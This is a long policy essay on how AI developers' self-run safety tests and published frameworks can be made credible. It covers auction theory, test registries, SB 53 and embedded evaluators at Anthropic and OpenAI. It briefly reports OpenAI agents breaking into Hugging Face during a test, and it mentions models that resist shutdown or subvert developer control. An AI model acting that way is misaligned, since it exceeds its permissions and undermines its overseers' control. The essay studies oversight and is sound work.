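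Liability works even when outsiders can't verify a test. In the second half of his paper, Grossman considers quality that nobody can check but that affects how often a product visibly breaks down. A confident seller will offer a full warranty against breakdowns, and customers will conclude that anyone who offers less is trying to mislead them. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate business customers for security breaches that its model causes, and a refusal would be informative. Tsoy also finds that larger fines for accidents increase investment in safety, although very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market.

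But a warranty protects the buyer, and the victims of a biological attack are unlikely to be the developer's customers. Courts could make the developer pay the victims too, which would raise its harm share, but they can't collect more than the company owns. Suppose the harm of 100 in the worked example comes from a one in a hundred chance of a disaster that costs 10,000, and the company is worth 300. Unless the law also requires the company to carry insurance, it bears at most 3 per cent of the harm, however strict the courts are. At that level it would release the dangerous model without restrictions.

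## The view that published commitments can make self-run tests credible

Supporters of published commitments want the developer to announce, before testing starts, which tests it will run, which scores would count as dangerous, and what it would do after a dangerous score. Outsiders can then compare what the developer did with what it promised, which is much easier than judging the model themselves. Customers and courts, by contrast, react after the developer has chosen a test, run it and decided what to say about it. Supporters still accept that the developer should run the tests, because it knows its model best. It has the model months before anyone else, it can build a variant that almost never refuses requests, and its staff know where earlier versions failed.

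Safety frameworks grew out of this idea. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, but by December 2025 only twelve companies had published a framework.

A commitment published before testing could stop a developer from repeating a test until the model passes, and it would expose a lenient test before anyone relied on the result. But the developer still needs a reason to keep the commitment, and that depends largely on whether anyone would notice if it didn't.

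### Departures with an innocent explanation

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study an auctioneer who promises to follow certain rules but talks to each bidder privately. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose someone bids $100 and the next-highest bid is $60. The auctioneer can charge the winner $99, and the winner can't object, because the bill has what Akbarpour and Li call an innocent explanation, which is that somebody else could have bid $99.

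An auctioneer's departure from the rules is *safe* if everything each bidder sees could also have happened if she had followed them. A mechanism is *credible* if the auctioneer can't expect to gain from any safe departure. She may also depart from the rules before the auction ends. A go-between who has promised to take a 10 per cent commission can quote the buyer more than the seller asked and keep the difference.

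The first-price auction is credible, unlike the second-price auction, because the winner must pay his own bid and knows what it was. An ascending auction is also credible, because if the auctioneer invents a rival bid to push up the price, the real bidder might drop out and leave her with an unsold item.

In second-price and ascending auctions, bidders do best by acting on their true values. First- and second-price auctions use sealed bids, which are quick to collect. Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction can combine credibility, honest bidding and a single round of sealed bids if it also maximises expected revenue and charges only the winner. Their proof assumes that bidders' values are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution.

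A developer's release rule can fail in the same way as a second-price auction. Suppose five outside experts each give a model a danger score from 0 to 10, and the developer promises to hold the model back if the average is above 5. The scores are 8, 8, 7, 6 and 6, which average 7, but the developer announces an average of 4 and releases the model. None of the experts can prove that the announced average is false. For example, an expert who gave an 8 can't rule out that the other four scores averaged 3.

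A promise to hold the release if any expert gives a score of 8 or more would be more credible. Both experts who gave an 8 would then see the release and know that the developer had broken its word. But the most nervous expert would decide for everyone. Alternatively, the developer could keep the average but publish each score beside the expert's name. It would also have to name the experts in advance, because otherwise it could invent experts with low scores to bring the average down.

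The false average goes unnoticed only as long as the experts don't share information with each other. Akbarpour and Li quote an explanation from an online advertising newsletter that overcharging persists because publishers and buyers don't combine their data. A confidentiality agreement that stops outside testers from talking to each other therefore makes it easier for a developer to cheat, even if its purpose is to protect trade secrets.

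Even a first-price auction can lose its credibility if the seller has private information. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, give an example with two bidders, each of whom values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Under the best rules, a seller with no costs sets a minimum price of 1, and a seller with a cost of 0.7 sets a minimum of 2. If a seller with no costs receives a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder, she can tell the second that the minimum is 2, as if her costs were high, and neither bidder can detect the lie. The second bidder pays 2 half the time, and otherwise she still has the first bid, so she expects about 1.83 instead of 1.67.

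A seller can solve this problem by announcing the minimum price to all bidders at once. Likewise, a developer privately knows how badly it needs to launch, and could relax its danger threshold once the first results come in. Publishing the threshold before the first test prevents this. But Banchio and colleagues warn that a seller might still make a deal with one bidder before the announcement. A developer could similarly run the test in secret first, then publish a threshold it knows the model will meet.

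### Promises that nobody can enforce

People sometimes follow a rule even when they could profit by secretly breaking it. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2023) tested this in a laboratory. Each auction had one seller and two buyers, whose values for an imaginary item were random whole numbers from 0 to 100. Subjects kept their roles for ten rounds, but the experimenters regrouped them anonymously after each round so that no seller could build a reputation. Only the seller and the winner saw the price.

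Each subject took part in one of four versions. In the first-price version and the enforced second-price version, the computer set the price. In the unenforced second-price version, the instructions included the usual rule, but the seller could charge the winner anything up to his bid. In the last version, the seller had the same freedom and the instructions included no rule.

| Version | Estimated bid per unit of value | Share of the gap between the bids that the seller took |
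|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.74 | 100% by rule |
| Second-price, enforced | 1.01 | 0% by rule |
| Second-price, unenforced | 0.83 | 60% |
| No rule | 0.75 | 87% |

Theory predicts that sellers in the unenforced version will always charge the full bid, and that buyers will bid as they would in a first-price auction. Only six of the 48 sellers charged the full bid in every round. Three never overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 23 always did. Those who sometimes overcharged took 36 per cent of the available gap on average, and those who always did took 91 per cent.

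Although nobody could enforce the stated rule, sellers were 14 percentage points more likely to overcharge without it. Dianat and Freer attribute the difference to an aversion to breaking rules. This supports publishing commitments even when outsiders can't verify them, because some of a developer's staff will feel bound by what it has published.

However, the rule restrained sellers least when they had most to gain. Each ten-token increase in the gap between the two bids made overcharging four percentage points more likely, even though a token was worth only five pence. Sellers also profited from breaking the rule, earning 53 tokens a round in the unenforced version and 36 in the enforced one. Unlike an AI company's customers, the buyers couldn't refuse to take part. A company also has a reputation to lose, but that only deters breaches that somebody might discover.

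### Registering tests and sealing results

A developer can make breaches of its commitments harder to hide by registering its tests before running them. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients. An AI developer could similarly file a public entry naming the model version, the questions, the tools available to the model, the number of runs and the score that would count as dangerous. It would then have to explain why it hadn't published the result of any registered test.

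Cryptography can also prevent the developer from altering results later. In a *commitment scheme*, the sender combines a message with a random number to produce a string of digits, and publishes only the string. Nobody can work out the message from the string. When the sender later reveals the message and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the message has not changed.

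*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) applies cryptographic commitments to Akbarpour and Li's problem. Bidders seal their bids and open them only after the auctioneer has forwarded all the sealed bids to everyone. This prevents the auctioneer from inventing a rival bid after seeing the real ones. But she can still seal many fake bids at different prices beforehand, then open the one that suits her and leave the rest closed.

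Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining anyone who leaves a bid unopened and giving the money to the winner. They prove that a large enough fine makes the auction credible when very high values are sufficiently rare. For some other distributions of values, no fine is large enough, even with a single bidder. The seals must also reach everyone, and according to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), later work showed that any public broadcast channel is sufficient for this. A public registry of AI tests could serve as that channel.

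The same trick would work on such a registry. The developer would seal every result, open the first pass and leave the failures closed. Suppose the developer's harm share is 0.04, the full release of a dangerous model is worth 6 to it, and customers reject any model without a pass. As in the last section, the test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5 per cent of the time, and errors are independent.

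If a developer pays a fine of 1 for each unopened result, it gains from hiding up to five failures. It can therefore run the test six times, which gives a dangerous model a 26 per cent chance of passing at least once. With a fine above 6, the developer would not hide even one failure, and the chance falls back to 5 per cent. But the right fine depends on what the release is worth. If the release were worth 60, a developer facing a fine of 7 would hide as many as eight failures.

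Inside a company, a tester who seals her report before the launch meeting can later prove what she wrote, whatever her managers put in the final version. Seals also let a developer keep dangerous details from the public by revealing a result only to a regulator, who can check that nobody has edited it since it was sealed.

Sealing a result proves only that nobody changed it afterwards. If the testers rushed their work or gave the model poor tools, the sealed score is still misleading. A registry also doesn't show trial runs that the developer carried out before registering. Someone would have to inspect the developer's computing records to find them.

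### Checking the overall pattern of results

Outsiders may be unable to check individual results but still see how often a developer's models pass. Lin and Liu (2022) study this kind of partial check in *Credible Persuasion*. In their model, a sender announces how she will assign messages and can then depart from that policy only in ways that leave the overall share of each message unchanged.

In their first example, 30 per cent of a dealer's cars are good, and people will buy a car only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. The dealer announces that she'll pass all the good cars and three-sevenths of the bad ones, so that 60 per cent pass. Buyers would buy the cars that pass if they trusted her. But an unsold good car is worth more to her than an unsold bad one, so she would rather fail all the good cars and pass more of the bad ones. Nobody can tell if she does this as long as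 60 per cent still pass, so buyers expect it and ignore her ratings.

In the other example, a school grades students for employers. The numbers are the same, but the school gains more from placing a good student than from placing a weak one. It has no reason to swap their grades, so employers can believe the grades.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a developer produces 100 models, of which 80 are safe, and announces the lenient test from the discussion of Bayesian persuasion, which passes every safe model and 21 per cent of dangerous ones. About 84 models should pass, including 4 dangerous ones. The developer could instead pass all 20 dangerous models and fail 16 safe ones. The pass rate would still be 84 per cent, but the chance that a passing model is safe would fall from 95 to 76 per cent.

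Whether the developer wants to swap a safe model's pass with a dangerous model's fail depends on λ, its share of the harm. If a pass leads to full release and a fail to restricted release, a pass is worth 4 to the developer when the model is safe and 4 − 80λ when it is dangerous. The swap therefore lowers the developer's payoff by 80λ. As long as λ is above zero, the developer has no reason to make the swap, and its reports stay informative.

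The dangerous model may also be more lucrative, though. A model unusually good at finding flaws in software is valuable to honest programmers as well as to criminals. Suppose that the full release of a dangerous model earns *g* more than that of a safe one. Swapping the two models' results now gains the developer *g* − 80λ. With a harm share of 0.2, the developer would swap them only if *g* were above 16, which is more than its entire ordinary earnings from a release. With a harm share of 0.04, it would swap them if *g* were above 3.2.

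Lin and Liu's result implies that no informative report is credible above that cutoff. If outsiders trusted one label more than another, the developer would give the trusted label to its dangerous models. Below the cutoff, the developer can do as well as if it had bound itself completely, if outsiders choose only between accepting and refusing a model. With more than two choices, it may do worse even if its interests align with theirs. A developer that earns and loses the same whether the model is safe or dangerous has no reason to swap results, so its reports can also be credible.

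All this assumes that outsiders can observe the pass rate reliably. Lin and Liu show that their results carry over to finite samples if the samples are large enough, but a frontier developer may release only a handful of major models a year. If an honest developer's models passed 84 per cent of the time, five in a row would all pass 42 per cent of the time. A developer that passed everything would therefore be hard to distinguish from an honest one for a long time. An honest developer's chance of an unbroken run of passes would fall below 5 per cent only at the 18th model, and by then the early models would be obsolete.

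A developer could promise to fail a fixed share of its models, but it releases so few that it might have to fail a safe model or pass a dangerous one to meet the quota. Outsiders would learn more from a pattern of smaller decisions. For example, the developer could publish how often its experts disagreed with its automated tests or its advisory group asked for further study.

### How much interference a test can survive

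Publishing a good procedure doesn't ensure that the people who carry it out can resist their bosses. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who publicly commissions a report from an institution that she partly controls. With probability *x*, the institution follows the announced procedure. Otherwise, the sender picks the message. The audience knows *x* but can't tell whether the sender picked the message.

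In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on the economy. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report, and the firm invests 1.5 on average. If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the firm discounts good news, so the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed. The firm then invests 4/3 on average. If the bank is even slightly less independent than that, no report can persuade the firm to make a large investment, and it always invests 1.

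For a developer, the institution is its own test team. Suppose again that outsiders think a model is 80 per cent likely to be safe and accept it only if they are at least 95 per cent confident. Even if the official test is perfect, a dangerous model passes whenever leadership interferes, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. After a pass, outsiders' confidence that the model is safe is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − *x*)). This reaches 95 per cent only if *x* is at least 15/19, or about 79 per cent.

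| Share of reports free of interference | Dangerous models that the official test can afford to pass | Models that outsiders accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 84% |
| 90% | 12% | 84% |
| 80% | 1% | 84% |
| 75% | Even a perfect test fails to persuade | 0% |

As interference grows, the developer has to announce a stricter test to keep its customers. In the central bank example, this strictness raises the firm's expected profit from 1/4 to 1/3. Here outsiders gain nothing, because interference lets through as many dangerous models as the stricter test catches. Below 79 per cent, the developer suddenly loses all its customers.

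The more confidence outsiders require in a test, the less interference they can tolerate. If they require 99 per cent confidence, 96 per cent of reports have to be free of interference. If they require only 90 per cent, 56 per cent is enough. A published commitment helps if it makes interference rarer, for instance by requiring the test team to send its report to the board and the chief executive at the same time. But outsiders can only guess how many reports are free of interference. If they overestimate the share, they will go on accepting models that they should refuse.

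In some circumstances the developer may not need to bind itself. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a corporation that wants a regulator to approve a project and may withhold what it finds. The corporation can still do as well as if it could commit fully, provided that it can always run at least one experiment and the regulator has a harsh enough response to punish it. A regulator that could refuse a release would have such a response. That would make up for the developer's lack of commitment, but it wouldn't produce a better test, because the outcome would be the same one the developer would have chosen if it could commit.

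### What the frameworks promise, and who can change them

A commitment can restrain a developer only if outsiders can recognise a breach, and many published frameworks make this difficult. In the texts METR compared, Amazon promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, and xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize". Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because they give it more flexibility while the science is young. Meta's commitment is firmer. It says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk, though Meta itself judges whether mitigation is possible.

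Vague wording makes it easier for a company to explain away a breach of its commitments. If it has promised appropriate safeguards, it can describe almost any safeguards as appropriate. A numerical threshold on a registered test would leave it less room to do this, although a badly chosen threshold could do harm, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of rigid cutoffs.

All twelve frameworks provide for revision, while only eight contain conditions for halting development. Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since one written in 2023 may miss dangers that matter in 2026. But the people who can amend the rules are usually those the rules are meant to restrain. At OpenAI, a proposed change to the framework goes through the same process as a release, so leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, under the version of the policy in force in 2025, the chief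 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The timing of an amendment matters at least as much as who approves it. A company that relaxes its threshold after seeing a bad score gains everything it could have gained by breaking its promise, and it can still truthfully say that it followed its policy. A simple remedy would be to apply amendments only to models that have not yet entered testing.

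### Competitors and Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Some frameworks also let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI's allows this if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar clause, which also required the company, if it relied on the clause, to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the United States government to regulate.

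Relaxing a promise to hold back a dangerous model can make sense when a rival has released a similar one. Suppose that, because of the rival's release, nine-tenths of the harm will happen whatever the developer does. A full release then adds harm of 10 rather than 100, and a restricted release adds 2 rather than 20. Society gains 4 from a restricted release and nothing from a full release or a hold. But a developer with a harm share of 0.2 gains 8 from a full release and 5.6 from a restricted one, so it will want to relax the promise further than society would like. The developer also judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

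Anthropic had promised to pause development of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

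Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments and competitors to adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly. It also said its tests often couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on regular public Risk Reports.

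Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters most when a competitor is close behind, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. A fixed threshold also provides a definite moment to raise an alarm. Chris Painter, a policy director at METR, told *Time* that he was worried about danger building up gradually without any such moment.

Anthropic has a point about promises that it wouldn't have kept. The earlier example of a company that would gain 2 by breaking its word and lose only 0.5 in reputation shows why outsiders shouldn't have relied on the pledge. An honest weaker promise may be more useful to them than a strong one that would fail under pressure. But this defence is awkward for the view that published commitments are enough, because the company that published the first framework removed its most demanding promise through its own procedures. It did so openly, so nobody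 had to detect a breach, but outsiders who noticed the change had no power to stop it.

### When a published promise becomes law

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, gives these promises some legal force. Large frontier developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores its own policy can break the law even if nobody is harmed. In the wording that METR quotes, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its danger thresholds. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

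The developer still writes the framework and can amend it, but it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Since the law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A fine of that size would rarely outweigh the profit from a launch, although bad publicity might.

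A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that says it "may" use a threshold runs little legal risk, while one that names an exact score could be sued for missing it. The European Union's Code of Practice partly corrects this, because developers that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

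An early dispute over California's Senate Bill 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour by any such model, that OpenAI had released this one without them, and that it had therefore violated the law.

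OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The two sides agreed about the model's classification and the missing safeguards but disagreed about what the framework meant. OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start, but it published that reading with the model, when it already knew which interpretation would permit the release. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes it had chosen itself. If OpenAI had clarified the clause and registered those substitute tests before it knew the model's results, outsiders could have checked its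 compliance without trusting its account of what it had meant.

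## The view that independent evaluators must work inside the company

Even if OpenAI had registered its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex in advance, outsiders would still have had to trust the company's account of how it ran them and what it tried beforehand. Supporters of embedded evaluation think only people working inside the company can check such things. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation with continuing access to a developer's systems, records and staff. The developer still designs and runs the tests and decides on release, while the evaluator checks this work and reports to the public.

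### What outsiders cannot check

A system card that reports one pass looks the same whether the developer ran the test once or ten times, but an evaluator with access to the computing logs can count the runs. She can also see whether the company ran a laboratory study it never mentioned, or gave its red-teamers a week instead of a month.

Outside testers have often had much less information. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings and no formal expectation that its work would affect deployment. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call these pilots audits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators still often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access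 but doesn't define the term.

Until recently, companies also called in outside testers only after training, shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued that September that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like this one, and it traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development. Evaluators also need training data to answer some questions about a finished model. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only the training data can show whether its developer trained it to do well on that test.

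A developer could in theory publish all of this evidence, but some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect.

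Evaluators inside the company can also hear from its staff. A tester who keeps quiet at work for fear of retaliation might talk to an evaluator in a private interview, where his managers couldn't easily identify him. The evaluator could then warn both the board and the public about problems they might not otherwise learn about.

### How much an auditor can conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that publication alone can't give outsiders the assurance they need, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to withstand deception.

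At higher levels, the auditor has more access and has to trust the company less. At the lowest level, she can conclude that a system matched the developer's claims when she examined it, provided the company gave her honest information. At the highest, her conclusion should hold even if the company has tried to mislead her, and it should stay current as the system changes.

Suppose a company deletes the records of nine failed evaluation runs before an auditor arrives. An auditor who spends two weeks with the files the company gives her will probably find a single pass that looks honest. An auditor who has monitored the company's computers since training began would notice the missing runs. A finding of "no evidence of selective reporting" could come from either kind of audit, so readers need to know how much access the auditor had as well as the result.

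### The evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. Developers must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
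2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their work, and be able to speak freely to the company's board. The developer may redact their findings only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
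4. Developers must not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Developers may make exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

Evaluators need all of these conditions together, because one with full access but no independence could leave out a dangerous result, and an independent one with poor access might never see it. The letter also treats embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency. The Forum has begun to turn some of the conditions into a written standard, AEF-1.

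### From the September pledges to actual terms

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic as a first step. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later. At the end of the month, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document whose four safety measures include independent evaluation. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it does not specify how companies should conduct the evaluations.

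Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

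CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's.

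OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the company's post, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each evaluator's task. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on Apollo's access.

| Developer and evaluator | Task | Access | Right to publish |
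|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people assess the risks of Anthropic's models and its practices | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors. No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Lowest tier | Only with Anthropic's approval |
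| Anthropic, Accenture | Evaluations, red-teaming, and tests of alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redactions. OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
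| OpenAI, METR | Search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a test of its monitors | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Search for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
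| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Researchers work at OpenAI and study its models' internals | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The evaluators are also funded differently. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the same announcement says pooled or government funding would be better.

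METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what Amodei promised. They fall slightly short of the Forum's fifth condition because Anthropic withholds its model architecture as well as other people's data. Anthropic worries that evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

SecureBio's terms fall much further short of a right to publish without editorial control. Anthropic has said it wants to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company, and will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review. This may be sensible for a new evaluator. But as long as Anthropic can block a review, a favourable one is weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have let an unfavourable one be published.

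### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

Several AI safety researchers say OpenAI's new AI safety program does not go far enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that the evaluators' tasks are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and the company has since fired him. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly.

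OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the evaluators have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's reply makes a reasonable case for starting with a limited pilot, but the critics are right about the pledge, since employees are not usually restricted to speaking with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz takes a similar view, praising OpenAI for voluntarily choosing good partners but noting that its announcement mentions the White House Accord and not Altman's stronger promise. Apollo describes the pilot as an ambitious first step, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access.

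The rule about approved staff removes much of the benefit of private interviews, because a tester still has to go through his managers before he can warn an evaluator.

The rule about official statements does less damage, because Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Suppose one in ten things Apollo hears from staff is damaging. OpenAI refuses to confirm any of these, and for confidentiality it also refuses to confirm one in five of the harmless ones. A refusal then raises the chance that the hidden information is damaging from 10 to 36 per cent. Readers learn something from each refusal, but less than they would if OpenAI refused only when the information was damaging.

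### Why an evaluator might go easy on a developer

An evaluator has interests of her own, so in the language of implementation theory she is another player. A developer can reward her for a favourable report with more work. Suppose that an unfavourable finding would lose her business worth *b*. If she hides the finding, there is a probability *p* that somebody will expose her, and exposure would cost her a penalty *L* in fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. She does better by being honest if

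*pL* > *b*

If an evaluator has $5 million of business at stake and faces a $20 million penalty for dishonesty, she stays honest only if the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent.

If only an accident could expose an evaluator, the penalty needed to deter it would be very large. Suppose a dangerous model causes a disaster one time in a hundred. The penalty would then have to exceed $500 million, but an evaluator can't lose more than it has. For comparison, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Even the threat of bankruptcy might not deter an evaluator of that size.

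A favourable report from an evaluator who depends on the developer is therefore less believable than an unfavourable one, because she would lose business by criticising the developer. But an evaluator can also have a reason to exaggerate danger. Donors who worry about catastrophic risk may give more after an alarming report, and a company that sells safeguards may find new customers. The same condition applies here, with *b* as the gain from a false alarm, so it makes sense to recheck alarming reports as well as reassuring ones.

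### Changing who pays and who chooses

Most of the proposed remedies reduce what the evaluator would lose by being honest. The figures below are illustrative and keep the penalty at $20 million.

| Arrangement | At stake in an unfavourable finding | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays a bonus of $3 million for a favourable finding | $8 million | 40% |
| The developer can drop the evaluator at any time | $5 million | 25% |
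| The contract has a fixed term, and only its renewal is at stake | $2 million | 10% |
| A common pool pays, and only some unrelated work is at stake | $0.5 million | 2.5% |

Rewards that depend on the finding do the most damage, and the Forum's letter rules them out. A fixed term protects the evaluator until renewal approaches, when she has a reason to please the company. A non-renewable term would remove that pressure, but she would have to leave just as she had learned how the company works. She might also hope to get a job there or to have her own firm bought. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but few evaluators could ignore the possibility of such an offer.

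A common pool would collect money from all developers and pay evaluators regardless of their findings. If the developers controlled the pool together, they could still favour lenient evaluators. They would have less influence if they paid a fixed levy to an independent body that ran the pool.

Random assignment addresses a different problem. Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can choose a lenient one. Suppose one organisation catches half of all dangerous models and another catches all of them. A developer that mainly wants a pass will hire the first. Choosing between them at random, with equal odds, would catch 75 per cent on average, and leniency would no longer win either organisation business. Today, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

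Having a second team recheck some reports makes it more likely that a hidden finding will be exposed. If that team would notice a hidden finding four times out of five, it has to recheck at least 31 per cent of reports to deter an evaluator with $5 million at stake. If a fixed term has cut the stake to $2 million, rechecking 12.5 per cent is enough. The second team must be independent too, or it will have the same reason to keep quiet. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random assignment, pooled payment and rechecks.

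Evaluators can also adopt their own conflict-of-interest rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Such rules help with personal conflicts, but they don't change who pays the organisation.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of embedded evaluation are useful. An evaluator with a desk, a company laptop and thousands of documents may still have no good way to show that a model is safe.

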